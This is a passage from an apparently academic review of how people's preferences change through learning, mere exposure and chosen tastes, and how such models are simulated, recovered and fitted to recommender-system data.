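The mere-exposure rule gives exactly the numbers in the first two rows if the diner's state starts at −1, the item is at 1 and the speed is 0.5. We therefore cannot tell from these choices whether the diner came to like Thai food or discovered that they already liked it.

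Discovery can also look like mere exposure in data from a whole group. Suppose half the people in a town like Thai food, the other half dislike it, and everybody tries it once. Only those who like it eat it again. The people who have eaten the most Thai food then like it best, even though eating it changed nobody's taste.

Unlike familiarity, discovery can lower liking from any starting point. A diner who expects 1 and gets −1 goes through the same estimates with the signs reversed. The mere-exposure rule lowers a rating only if it is already above the ceiling set by the item vector. Satiation can also lower liking, but its effect wears off after a break, which would not restore a mistaken expectation.

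Discovery also slows as evidence accumulates. If a person's taste is fixed but their enjoyment varies from one occasion to the next, the best estimate of that taste is the average over all occasions, so each new one counts for less. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) derive the learning rate for a consumer who estimates tastes this way. If the consumer tries a good on its own and has no prior guess about it, the rate is 1 on the first trial, 1/2 on the second and 1/t on trial t. The shrinking rates in the table treat the diner's initial guess as one extra experience, so a meal one point better than expected raises the estimate by 0.2 if it is the fourth and by 0.01 if it is the ninety-ninth.

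To establish discovery, an analyst has to compare early and late reactions to surprises of the same size. Shrinking changes are not enough, because the changes in the first row also shrink as the gap closes. A learner whose learning rate never falls would fail this test, but a constant rate makes sense mainly for someone who suspects that their taste is changing.

### Helping someone who is still learning

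A system that mistakes a beginner's choices for settled preferences can do harm. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study this in a game with several options, each with an unknown average reward. In every round the person suggests an option, and a robot sees the suggestion but may pick a different one. The person then experiences the reward, which the robot never sees. The goal is to keep regret low, where regret is the reward lost compared with always picking the best option.

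If the person already knows what they like and only slips now and then, the robot can pick whatever the person has suggested most often, and the expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. The same robot can fail when the person is still learning what they like. Suppose a diner's usual café is always worth 0.5, and a new one is worth 1 on 80% of visits and 0 on the rest. The diner suggests the new café first and has a bad visit. From then on the diner suggests the usual café, and the robot, which breaks ties by the latest suggestion, agrees every time. They never return to the new café, although it is better on average, and the growing record of suggestions looks like stronger and stronger evidence that the diner prefers the usual one.

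Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this trap if the person suggests the option with the best average reward to date more often than any other. The robot keeps trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise follows the most frequent suggestion. The average regret per round then goes to zero.

A person who learns badly alone may be the easiest for a robot to help. Someone following a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift repeats an option that just paid off and otherwise switches to another at random, so they keep returning to poor options forever. But if rewards are either 0 or 1, the robot can infer the last reward exactly from each suggestion the person makes, and so can do as well as if it had observed the rewards itself.

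In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, Chan and colleagues trained a robot for each of several kinds of learner, and one more robot for a person who already knows the best option. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
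| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options they are unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that wrongly assumed settled preferences harmed three of the four learners who had room to improve, whom it would otherwise have helped. For three of the five learners, it also gave the true rewards a lower probability after seeing five choices than before seeing any.

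When the robot had to decide between acting and letting the person act, it learned to try options evenly at first so that the person could experience them, then watch what the person picked, and finally keep picking the apparent favourite. A recommender could do the same for a new user by showing a varied selection first and inferring preferences later. However, the simulations involve no real people, and they assume that trying an option never changes how much the person enjoys it. If mere exposure also increases liking, the robot's early trials create some of the liking that it later observes.

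### What an observer can infer

A system that only watches has a harder task, because it can't make the person try anything. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what such a system can infer about the rewards behind a learner's actions. Their answer depends on which of two assumptions the learner satisfies.

Under the first assumption, the person is a no-regret learner, whose average loss of reward per step goes to zero. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the person did last. With rewards between 0 and 1, an observer who follows these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the learner. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person likes the other options. Someone who always picks the first of three dishes may value them at 1, 0 and 0, or may like all three equally.

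Under the second assumption, the person picks by the many-option logistic rule, using estimates that approach the true rewards. They keep picking inferior options occasionally, and how often they pick each option depends on how much they like it. The observer can therefore convert each option's share of the person's picks into a reward. For example, if the person picks A over B 80% of the time, the utility gap is the familiar 1.386.

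The effect of early mistakes on this estimate fades as the person makes more choices. Suppose they pick A and B equally often in the first 100 choices and then pick A 80% of the time. The estimated gap is 1.21 after 1,000 choices and 1.37 after 10,000. Pooling all the choices works here because the person's taste was fixed and they eventually learned what it was, whereas in the earlier example the taste itself reversed.

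Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that under this second assumption the observer's average error goes to zero, for repeated choices and for tasks in which each action changes the situation. The observer must know how sharply the person's choices follow their estimates, and rewards count only relative to their average. The bound is loose for options the person rarely picks, because it divides by the smallest choice share.

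They describe their assumptions as weaker than those of Chan and colleagues, who modelled a person who picks noisily among known options or greedily follows past averages. The usual methods of inferring rewards from behaviour also require the person to act nearly optimally from the start. The new theorems allow any method of learning and an early period of bad choices, but they require the learning to succeed. The diner who gave up on the better café after one bad visit neither acted nearly optimally from the start nor learned successfully, and for such people Chan and colleagues' model makes weaker assumptions.

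The proofs also assume that each action's reward is fixed, so in a simple repeated choice a person would learn exactly how good an option is from one trial. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to rewards that vary by chance. Modellers of tastes need that case most, because people can seldom tell from one good meal whether they like a cuisine.

### What a bundle teaches

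People often consume things together, such as songs in a playlist or coffee with cake. In Della Lena and colleagues' model, the consumer experiences only the total enjoyment of each bundle, plus noise, and estimates the value of each item by linear regression on everything consumed so far.

How much a customer learns depends on which combinations they have had. The table shows this for a customer who has visited a café twelve times. The second column gives the variance of the customer's estimate for coffee, as a multiple of the variance of the noise in a single visit. The estimate for cake has the same variance.

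| Twelve visits | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Ten with both, one with coffee only, one with cake only | 0.52 |
| Six with coffee only, six with cake only | 0.17 |
| Four with both, four with coffee only, four with cake only | 0.17 |

The customer in the first row has had coffee eleven times and the one in the second row only six times, yet the first knows much less about how much they like it. The first customer knows what coffee and cake are worth together but not how much of that value comes from each. Another visit with both would lower the variance only from 0.524 to 0.522. A visit with coffee alone would lower it to 0.34 for coffee and to 0.38 for cake, even though the customer would eat no cake.

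If that coffee turns out one point better than expected, the customer's estimate for coffee rises by 0.34 and the estimate for cake falls by 0.31. The customer now attributes to coffee some of the pleasure they had attributed to cake. An analyst who saw the customer stop ordering cake might look for satiation or a change in taste, but neither has occurred.

Della Lena and colleagues prove that offering single goods equally often gives the fastest learning, but they compare only bundles of the same total size. With full portions, the offers in the third row of the table produce equally fast learning. So combining goods does not in itself slow learning, but always combining the same ones does.

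A provider who knows a customer's mistakes can exploit this. Suppose the customer from the first row overrates coffee by one point and underrates cake by one point. Coffee with cake is then, on average, as good as the customer expects, so the customer has no reason to correct either estimate. The provider gains nothing extra on the pair, because the mistakes cancel, but can later sell coffee on its own for a point more than it is worth to the customer. Della Lena and colleagues show that a bundle can even raise the estimate of something the customer already overrates. Here, a slightly larger piece of cake would raise the estimate for coffee, but only by about 0.001 points per visit, so the more serious danger is that the bundle prevents a correction.

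A provider who doesn't know which mistakes customers are making can still influence how fast they learn. Repeating the combinations customers have had most often slows learning, while breaking up those combinations speeds it. Della Lena and colleagues compare the repetition to recommenders' tendency to keep showing what is already popular. In their model of a monopolist who cannot observe tastes, familiar combinations are more profitable if the monopolist expects customers to be disappointed on average, and new ones are more profitable if it expects them to be pleasantly surprised.

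This assumes a consumer who remembers every experience and weighs them as a statistician would. Real customers may credit the cake for a good experience because it was pretty. The point about constant pairing still holds, because even a perfect statistician could not separate the effects of two things that always come together.

### Preferences made while deciding

People can discover how much they enjoy something only if that enjoyment is already fixed. In a 1995 article on the construction of preference, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often build a preference when somebody asks for one. He retold a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as they are, like a person with known tastes. The second calls them as he sees them, like a person discovering their tastes. The third insists that they are nothing until he calls them, like a person who builds a preference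 when asked.

His best-known evidence is the preference reversal. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but ask a higher price to sell the second bet. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since each bet states its odds and prizes in full. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning can reproduce some of the shifting and inconsistent judgments that psychologists attribute to construction. Their model can explain why a person values cake differently after encountering it in different contexts, but not why the same person ranks the same two bets one way when choosing between them and another way when pricing them.

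Preferences that people form on the spot can last. In experiments published in 1999, Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely found that making choices, especially hard ones, helped stabilize people's preferences in an unfamiliar area. This finding and the corrected free-choice experiments suggest that a model may need one update for the act of choosing and another for what the person then experiences.

Economists have also modelled people who choose their preferences. In the theory of Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. They evaluate a possible new worldview partly by their current standards and partly by the new ones. In the version that Bernheim and colleagues analyse in their online appendix, the person picks the worldview with the highest value of

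λ × utility by current standards + (1 − λ) × utility by new standards

where both utilities refer to what the person would do after the change. The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a person with a flexible mindset has a low one.

Suppose a listener values jazz at 3 and pop at 1, and could adopt a taste that values pop at 4. If both kinds of music are available, keeping the old taste is worth 3. Switching means listening to pop, which is worth λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 4, where λ is the weight on the old taste. The listener switches only if λ is below 1/3. But if the listener expects to hear only pop, keeping the old taste is worth 1, and switching is worth 1.3 even when λ is 0.9. The listener adopts the taste that suits the music available, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

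Such a theory can be tested only if some behaviour would contradict it. *Revealed Deliberate Preference Changes* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2020) gives conditions that behaviour must meet if a related model is true. In that model, a person decides whether a newly noticed attribute, such as a job candidate's experience, should matter to them.

### Chosen preferences in simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) adapted the theory to simulate users. They wanted to test a method that uses recorded feeds and clicks to predict how a recommender will change its users' preferences. Checking those predictions requires knowing the users' true preferences, which the researchers could look up in a simulation.

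Each simulated user expects future feeds to contain mostly what is common in the current one. Carroll and colleagues model this by cubing each item type's share of the feed, then rescaling the shares to sum to 100%. If 60% of the feed is sport and 40% is news, the user expects 77% sport. The user then tends to adopt preferences that would make the expected feed enjoyable, judging enjoyment with a weight of 0.9 on current preferences and 0.1 on the new ones. A logistic rule makes this choice partly random. The recommender can therefore move users' preferences by changing what they expect to see.

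As printed, the formula for this choice averages over the items in the expected feed without letting the user pick among them according to the new preferences. The user's enjoyment of the feed, judged by their current preferences, is therefore the same for every candidate set of new preferences and cancels out. As a result, the weight of 0.9 makes the new preferences more random instead of keeping them close to the old ones. In the original theory, current standards matter because a person who changes their worldview also acts differently. A simulation meant to have users who are reluctant to change needs to let them choose items according to their new preferences.

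Curmei and colleagues object that the simulation's designers never discuss whether this theory applies to recommendation. The question is fair, since adopting a worldview is a bigger change than getting used to a video feed. They add that an explicit psychological model could have shown which parameter values make these users behave like users under mere exposure. Carroll and colleagues themselves warn that their results may not carry over to real people. Their method learns only from feeds and choices, so it does not assume the theory. But they tested it only on simulated users who follow the theory, so it is unknown whether it works for other kinds of preference change.

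An experiment could test whether people choose preferences to suit the future. Two groups would watch the same sports videos for a week, but only one would know beforehand that the videos will stop afterwards. If people do choose preferences this way, the group that expects the videos to continue should come to like sport more than the other group does. Mere exposure predicts the same change in both groups.

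### Choosing between learning and taste change

The choice of model should depend on whether enjoyment changes or only the expectation of it. A modeller who can question people should assign the items at random, ask before each trial how much the person expects to enjoy the item, and ask afterwards how much they did. If enjoyment stays level and expectations move towards it, a learning model is appropriate. If enjoyment changes and a break from the item doesn't reverse the change, the model needs a rule for changing tastes. Both can happen in the same person, in which case the model should track the person's preferences separately from their estimate of those preferences.

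When only choices are observed, varying the order of experiences can help distinguish learning from mere exposure. One group tries A ten times and then B ten times, while another does the reverse. After a break, everyone chooses between A and B. A learner who judges each item separately ends up with the same estimates in either order. The mere-exposure rule predicts a difference between the groups. If its speed is 0.1, people start out indifferent, and A and B have length 1 and share no features, then 60% of those who tried B last choose B, compared with 40% of those who tried A last. Detecting this difference takes about 95 people per group.

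If neither test is possible, a modeller can reasonably start with a learning model for things a person has rarely tried and a taste-change model for things they know well. Someone who stops liking a dish after eating it twice has probably learned something about it, but after two hundred times there is little left to learn, so a change in taste is more likely.

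## Testing a model in simulation before fitting it

An update rule that looks reasonable for one step can produce absurd behaviour over a thousand. The recommender makes this harder to foresee, because its picks depend on the user's ratings, which depend on its earlier picks. Dean and colleagues describe the user and the recommender as coupled systems, each taking the other's output as input. Modellers can seldom work out by hand how such systems will behave in the long run, so they simulate them. Before anyone collects data, they can also use simulation to check whether a planned study could estimate the model's parameters or distinguish the model from its rivals.

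### Simulated users and recommenders

Curmei and colleagues drew the item vectors and the user's initial preference state at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. They used 1,000 two-dimensional items to plot how preferences moved, and 5,000 eight-dimensional items to study ratings and variety. In each round, the recommender picked an item, the user rated it, and the user's state changed according to the rule being tested, plus a small random amount.

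The recommender cannot see the state. It starts with a random guess and corrects it after each rating:

next estimate = (1 − shrinkage) × estimate + learning rate × (rating − predicted rating) × item vector

The shrinkage is a small number that keeps the estimate from growing too large. Curmei and colleagues compared four ways of picking an item:

- Uniform selection gives every item the same chance.
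- Constant selection repeats one item in every round.
- Greedy selection picks the item with the highest predicted rating.
- Softmax selection picks at random but favours items with high predicted ratings.

In softmax selection, the recommender picks each item with probability proportional to exp(β × predicted rating / length of the estimate). Suppose the predicted ratings of three items, divided by that length, are 1, 0 and −1. With β = 1, the recommender picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With β = 3, it picks the first item 95% of the time. Curmei and colleagues call β a temperature, but it is the inverse of the usual temperature, so a higher β makes the picks less random.

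Under mere exposure with a speed of 0.1, the user's preferences settle on whichever item a constant or greedy recommender keeps repeating. With uniform selection, they stay near zero because the items pull in all directions. If the random changes are left out, the update rule implies that their typical distance from zero is about 23% of a typical item's length. With softmax selection, the preferences wander through the space of items, and a higher β keeps them further from zero. The ratings stay fairly steady even though the content changes, which Curmei and colleagues offer as a testable prediction. They also use this wandering in a recommender that deliberately moves preferences.

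Operant conditioning instead makes ratings rise and fall repeatedly. The swings are larger and faster when β is high, and faster when users give more weight to their recent ratings.

Hedonic adaptation alone returns the user to the baseline, so the more informative simulations combine it, at a speed of 0.01, with each of the other rules. The user then wanders less under mere exposure, and under operant conditioning the user's swings stay in the direction of the baseline. With uniform selection and a mere-exposure speed of 0.1, however, the pull toward the baseline is weak, and the average state is only an eleventh of the way there from zero.

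These patterns could have come from errors in the recommender's estimates of the user's preferences. Curmei and colleagues therefore repeated the simulations with a recommender given the true preferences, and found largely the same patterns. The relative speeds of the psychological effects matter more. In one combination of mere exposure and operant conditioning, preferences moved much as they do under mere exposure alone, but halving the speed of mere exposure brought back the oscillations.

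### Why operant conditioning makes ratings oscillate

Suppose a user initially expects ratings of 0, and a greedy recommender finds an item that the user rates above 0. This pleasant surprise moves the user's state towards the item, so the next rating is higher and the recommender picks the item again. The user's expectation lags behind because it is an average of past ratings, so the next rating is another pleasant surprise. Ratings climb until the expectation catches up.

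From then on, noise determines whether a rating is slightly better or slightly worse than expected, and the two outcomes have very unequal effects. Suppose the item is at 1, the speed is 0.1, and the user's state and expectation have both long been at 0.8. With the corrected surprise formula, a rating of 0.9 raises the state by about 0.001, while a rating of 0.7 lowers it by about 0.011. The disappointment has nine times the effect here because the rule's imbalance between good and bad surprises grows with the user's liking for the item.

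The decline can then sustain itself. A lower state produces lower ratings, which also disappoint the user because the expectation falls slowly. The recommender keeps picking the same item because the user's preferences have become weaker without changing direction. Eventually the user has almost no preferences left. Once the expectation has also fallen far enough, another item happens to surprise the user pleasantly, and the cycle starts again.

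Whether the decline continues depends on how fast the expectation adjusts. After the rating of 0.7, the user's state is 0.789. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expectation falls only to 0.795, so the next rating will on average disappoint again, and the shortfall initially grows by about 6% per round. With a discount factor of 0.5, the expectation falls to 0.75, so the next rating is on average a pleasant surprise and the decline stops. Longer item vectors can bring the decline back, because the same surprise then changes the rating by more.

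Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such oscillations. They suggest that softmax recommendation may be a kind of repeated stimulus that psychologists have not studied, or that the model may be wrong. Their simulated users stay near zero for several rounds and seem to give too much weight to early experience, so one change they propose is to lower the discount factor. But lowering it made the oscillations more frequent in their simulations.

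### Models in which preferences run away

Curmei and colleagues also criticise two earlier models for their long-run behaviour. The older one is from *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019). In its simulations, a user has a separate level of interest in each item, and the probability of a click is the logistic function of that level. Each click raises the interest by a fixed step, and each time the user doesn't click, it falls by the same step. A user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time, so the interest rises on average, which makes further clicks more likely. With 100 items, five of them shown at a time, every recommender except the random one soon narrowed its picks to about five items.

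Jiang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, interest in an item that keeps reappearing grows towards plus or minus infinity. Curmei and colleagues find this unlimited growth implausible. They compare the model to mere exposure, although in the simulations an item that the user sees but does not click becomes less attractive, which mere exposure does not predict.

Even if a user's interest grows without limit, their click rate only approaches 100%. A user with an interest of 10 already clicks 99.995% of the time, so raising it to 100 changes almost nothing. The implausible result is that the user practically never stops clicking. With a step of 0.01, it would take 1,000 more refusals than clicks to bring an interest of 10 back to zero.

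Jiang and colleagues also do not claim that all preferences run away. In an appendix they analyse the rule

next interest = (1 + k) × interest + b

and show that interest stays bounded if k is between −2 and 0. Mere exposure to a repeated item at 1, with a speed of 0.1, is this rule with k = −0.1 and b = 0.1. They acknowledge that the real dynamics are usually unknown, and ask how a recommender could slow the process down if interest in some items did run away. The best remedies in their simulations were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items.

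Jiang and colleagues' claim that this happens under "very mild conditions" is harder to defend. It holds for what they call weak degeneracy, which requires only that interest eventually passes every limit, even if it keeps coming back. Curmei and colleagues' simulated users also meet this definition, because of the random changes in their preferences. Interest passes every limit permanently only if, once it is high enough, it keeps rising on average by at least a fixed amount per exposure. This assumption rules out satiation and hedonic adaptation, so it is the one that most needs psychological evidence. It also fails for about half the items in Jiang and colleagues' own simulation, because they draw the steps from a range that includes negative numbers. With a negative step, a click lowers interest, which pulls it back towards zero.

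The other model comes from Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. The recommender gives each item a score and converts it into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. The user's true probability is always more extreme than this prediction:

true probability = predicted probability + sensitivity × remaining distance × drift

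The remaining distance is measured from the prediction to 1 if the score is positive and to 0 if it is negative. The drift is 2.33 × score × exp(−score²). If the score and the sensitivity are both 0.5, the recommender predicts 62% but the true probability is 79%. When the recommender learns this, it raises the score to 1.35 and its prediction to 79%, but the true probability rises to 85%. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the recommender's estimate of the user's preferences gets longer in every round, as long as it does not start at zero and the items vary enough. In their simulations, the predicted probability of liking an item moves towards 0 or 1.

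Curmei and colleagues object that the recommender's estimate changes the user's true preferences directly, which may get the causal relationship wrong, because a recommender can influence people only through what it shows them. In the model, if a software fault reset an item's score from 3 to 0, the user's true probability of liking it would immediately drop from 95% to 50%, even though the user had seen nothing new.

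In the model's defence, an accurate score can stand in for what the user already likes. The drift also fades for items the user likes strongly. At a score of 3, the true probability is only 0.002 percentage points above the prediction, so the score can keep rising without limit and hardly change the user's behaviour. The model also improves on Jiang and colleagues' model by using a reaction to one item to inform predictions about similar items.

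Kalimeris and colleagues support their proposed remedy with a three-week Facebook experiment that had 37,000 users in each group. The users had been seeing a lot of videos with borderline nudity, and the researchers cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for one group. That group saw fewer of them and interacted with content up to 2% more. But the experiment did not measure preferences. Users who had never liked these videos might have reacted the same way, so the result is not evidence that recommendations had amplified anyone's taste.

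Evidence from real platforms is also mixed. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, describes audits in which blindly following recommendations leads to increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. But records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme content in other ways, such as through links from other websites. The simulated users in both amplification models see only what the recommender shows them, so the simulations resemble the audits more than they resemble real use.

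Researchers continue to build models that predict polarisation. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) prove that polarisation occurs in a system where creators also adapt their content. Other models include a force that limits how far people's opinions move. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) cites extensive empirical support for the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people influence one another's opinions but remain attached to their initial views.

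A model can keep preferences bounded and still be implausible. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), a simulated user for testing recommenders, keeps each of its three psychological states between 0 and 1 by replacing any value outside that range with the nearest limit. Adding this step to a rule that makes preferences grow without limit would bound them, but they could still get stuck at the maximum. A modeller should therefore check how simulated users behave in the long run, and whether their preferences ever change direction.

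### Parameter recovery

A model that behaves plausibly may still have parameters that the available data cannot reveal. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend testing this with parameter recovery:

1. Choose parameter values from the range expected in real people.
2. Simulate the planned study with these values.
3. Fit the model to the simulated data as if they were real.
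4. Compare the fitted values with the true ones, and repeat with many other values.

They demonstrate this by simulating 1,000 learners, who each make 1,000 choices between two slot machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time. The learners correct their estimates after each surprise, and one number sets how closely their choices follow those estimates. The fitted values were close to the true ones when this number was between 1 and 10. Recovery was worse below that range, where choices are too erratic to infer much about learning from them, and above it, where choices look almost the same whatever the exact number.

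Researchers often summarise parameter recovery with the correlation between true and fitted values. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 for the two parameters of its best model, from 200 simulated data sets. But if a method always returned half the true speed of the mere-exposure effect, the correlation would still be 1. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend also plotting the fitted values against the true ones, which would reveal such a bias. They also advise checking whether the fitted parameters correlate with one another when the true ones do not. Such a correlation means that the method can compensate for an error in one parameter with an error in another.

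Leaving out a process that seems irrelevant can also make the estimates less accurate. Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a preference for the left-hand slot machine, then fitted models with and without this bias. Including it greatly improved the estimates of both the learning rate and the sharpness of choice. A model of recommendations might similarly need to include people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top of the page.

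Success in such a test shows only that the method works in the best case, because the simulated people follow the fitted model exactly and real people do not. Failure is more informative, since a method that cannot find the parameters under these conditions is unlikely to find them in real data. Wilson and Collins warn that a bug in the code may have caused the failure.

### Model recovery

A similar test shows whether the data could identify the right model among several candidates:

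1. Simulate many data sets from each candidate, with realistic parameter values.
2. Fit every candidate to every data set.
3. Record which candidate wins each time, using a score that penalises extra parameters.
4. Tabulate how often each candidate wins for each true model.

A common score for comparing models is the Bayesian information criterion, which is −2 times the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the data under the fitted model) plus the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of observations. The model with the lowest score is selected. Without the penalty for additional parameters, the most flexible model would nearly always be selected. A table called a confusion matrix shows how often each model is selected for data simulated from each of the models. Ideally, each model is selected for all the data sets simulated from it.

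A model that always wins on its own simulated data may still be only weakly supported when it wins on real data. Wilson and Collins compared five models of the slot-machine task. The simplest, which chooses at random, won on all of its own data sets, while the most complex won on only 30% of its own. But noisy data from the other models also looked random, so the random model won on some of those data sets too. If all five models are equally likely beforehand, a winning random model has only a 54% chance of having produced the data, compared with 97% for the most complex model. Researchers therefore need to calculate both how often each model wins on its own data and how likely a winning model is to have produced the data. *The value of confidence* does this with 250 simulated data sets for each combination of parameter values.

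The results also depend on the parameter values used in the simulation. When Wilson and Collins made the simulated choices less noisy, the models became much easier to tell apart. Using values estimated from actual participants helps keep the test realistic. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* does this for 12 models and reports strong recovery of nearly all of them.

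### Two models with identical ratings

Model recovery can fail completely, even for two of the simplest rules. Suppose a service shows someone the same item, with a value of 1, in every round. The person's state p starts at 0 and changes through mere exposure at a speed of 0.1 and hedonic adaptation at a speed of 0.01, with a baseline of 0:

next p = p + 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.01 × (0 − p) = p + 0.1 − 0.11 × p

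Another person has only hedonic adaptation, at a speed of 0.11 and with a baseline of 0.909 (exactly 10/11):

next p = p + 0.11 × (10/11 − p) = p + 0.1 − 0.11 × p

The equations are the same, so both states go from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.189, and reach 0.821 after 20 rounds. If the noise is also the same, every possible series of ratings has the same probability under both models, so collecting more ratings of this kind cannot help tell the models apart.

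The same problem arises for any other speeds and baseline, so the two models always fit equally well. The combined model has one more parameter, which costs it 4.6 points on the Bayesian information criterion with 100 ratings. It therefore loses every time, even on its own data:

| Model that produced the ratings | Combined model wins | Adaptation alone wins |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure and adaptation | 0% | 100% |
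| Adaptation alone | 0% | 100% |

If the two models are equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely after the comparison selects the adaptation-only model. Parameter recovery also fails, because within the combined model, a mere-exposure speed of 0.05, an adaptation speed of 0.06 and a baseline of 0.833 would again produce the same ratings.

The models behave differently during a rest period. If the service stops showing the item after 20 rounds and adaptation continues as time passes, the first person's state falls back towards 0, while the second person's continues to rise towards 0.909.

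| Rounds of rest | Mere exposure and adaptation | Adaptation alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.821 |
| 10 | 0.742 | 0.882 |
| 50 | 0.497 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.909 |

Simulation can also help researchers decide how long the rest should be. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* explains that model recovery shows under which designs, sample sizes and noise levels researchers can distinguish their models. If the noise in a rating has a standard deviation of 0.5 and everyone has the same parameters, researchers need to average about 52 ratings for the gap after 10 rounds of rest to be twice the standard error. After 50 rounds, six ratings are enough. Each person should rate the item only once after the rest, because rating it exposes them to it again.

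Showing a different item can separate the models faster. If the service shows an item with a value of −1 straight after the 20 rounds, the first person's state falls to 0.630 and the second person's rises to 0.830. This single exposure creates a larger gap than 10 rounds of rest. But a sudden change of content might also surprise people, so the rest period is better for a modeller who wants to rule out operant conditioning.

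## Estimating the model from ratings and choices

Once simulation has shown which study could recover a model's parameters, a modeller can run that study and fit the model. Fitting usually means finding the parameter values, such as how quickly mere exposure increases liking, that make the recorded ratings or choices most probable. This is harder than for a static model because the preference state is hidden and keeps changing, so the modeller has to use the same data to estimate both the state and the rule that changes it.

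### The data a fit needs

An update rule takes a person's experience as its input, so the data should include every item the person saw, with times, not just the ones they clicked. If nine unrecorded exposures precede each recorded click, fitting a mere-exposure model will assign the effect of all ten to the click and overestimate how fast preferences change with exposure. Exposure elsewhere, such as hearing the same song on the radio, causes the same error. Researchers can avoid outside exposure by using items that nobody has encountered before, like the invented products in the experiment by Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield.

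Participants should rate some items more than once. If a person's ratings rise over a month in which they never rate the same thing twice, their taste may have changed or the later items may have been better. A shared set of anchor items, rated at several fixed points, helps separate these explanations. But rating an item also exposes the person to it, so some participants should rate the anchors only at the end. The other items should come in random order so that the better ones don't cluster at one end of the study. The study also needs rest periods, as the repeated-item example in the previous section showed.

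The data should also record why the system showed each item, ideally as the probability of picking it. Suppose 100 listeners choose jazz with probability 0.7 and another 100 with probability 0.3, regardless of what they have heard before. A recommender that can roughly predict which group each listener is in plays jazz to 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Of the 100 people who heard jazz, about 62 later choose it, compared with 38 of the 100 who didn't. Hearing jazz therefore appears to have led 24 more people to choose it, although it changed nobody's taste.

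An analyst who knows the recommender's probabilities can remove this bias by weighting each listener by one divided by the probability of what happened to them. A jazz fan who heard jazz counts 1.25 times (1/0.8), and one who didn't hear it counts 5 times (1/0.2). After weighting, the share choosing jazz is one half both among listeners who heard it and among those who didn't, so the apparent effect is zero. The method fails if the recommender plays jazz to every fan, because that leaves no fans who didn't hear it to compare with the rest. To learn from its own records, a service therefore has to leave some recommendations to chance.

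In their work on satiation, Liu and colleagues point out that such records have a second bias, because people with strong opinions are more likely to write reviews. Knowing why the system showed an item doesn't correct for this, because people decide whether to review the item after it is shown. Liu and colleagues' algorithm instead collects new data by playing each option repeatedly, then estimates how satiation builds up.

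### People who arrive with a past

A service's records begin when a person joins, but their preferences began forming long before. Economists call this the initial-conditions problem. If satiation halves every day, the satiation a person starts with is almost gone after a week, so an analyst can discard the first week of records. The starting state lasts longer when taste changes slowly. With a mere-exposure speed of 0.015, 22% of the starting state remains after 100 exposures, so the analyst has to estimate it for each person along with the other parameters.

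In choice data, a person's first recorded choice already reflects their lasting taste and earlier habits. If a model treats that choice as a neutral starting point, its estimate of the effect of past choices will include some of the differences between people, even if the model has a constant for each person.

An experiment can create different histories on purpose. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines the effects that such an experiment should separate. The paper studies doctors and other professionals who get advice from an algorithm, but its definitions also work for a music service that introduces a new feature. The table shows invented results for four groups on the same day.

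| During the past month | Today | Songs played today |
|---|---|---|
| No feature | No feature | 10 |
| No feature | Feature | 14 |
| Feature | Feature | 11 |
| Feature | No feature | 9 |

The immediate effect is the reaction to getting the feature for the first time, 14 − 10 = +4 songs. A one-day trial would measure only this effect. The habituation effect is the difference that a month of earlier use makes to people who have the feature today, 11 − 14 = −3. The two add up to the global effect of +1. Wang and Baiocchi call the remaining comparison, 9 − 10 = −1, the skilling effect, because they worry about professionals who lose skills by relying on an algorithm. In a model of preferences, it is the effect that lasts after the exposure ends.

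Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour under repeated exposure. They propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects. Some participants always get the treatment, some never do, and the rest start or stop at different, randomly chosen times. The design assumes that people don't react to a treatment before it starts, which may be false if they know it is coming.

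### Why the obvious regression fails

A simple way to estimate the speed of mere exposure is to have people rate an item, show it to them again and have them rate it a second time. Under the update rule, the rating moves a fraction g of the way towards the item. The analyst regresses the change in rating on the distance between the item and the first rating, and the slope estimates g.

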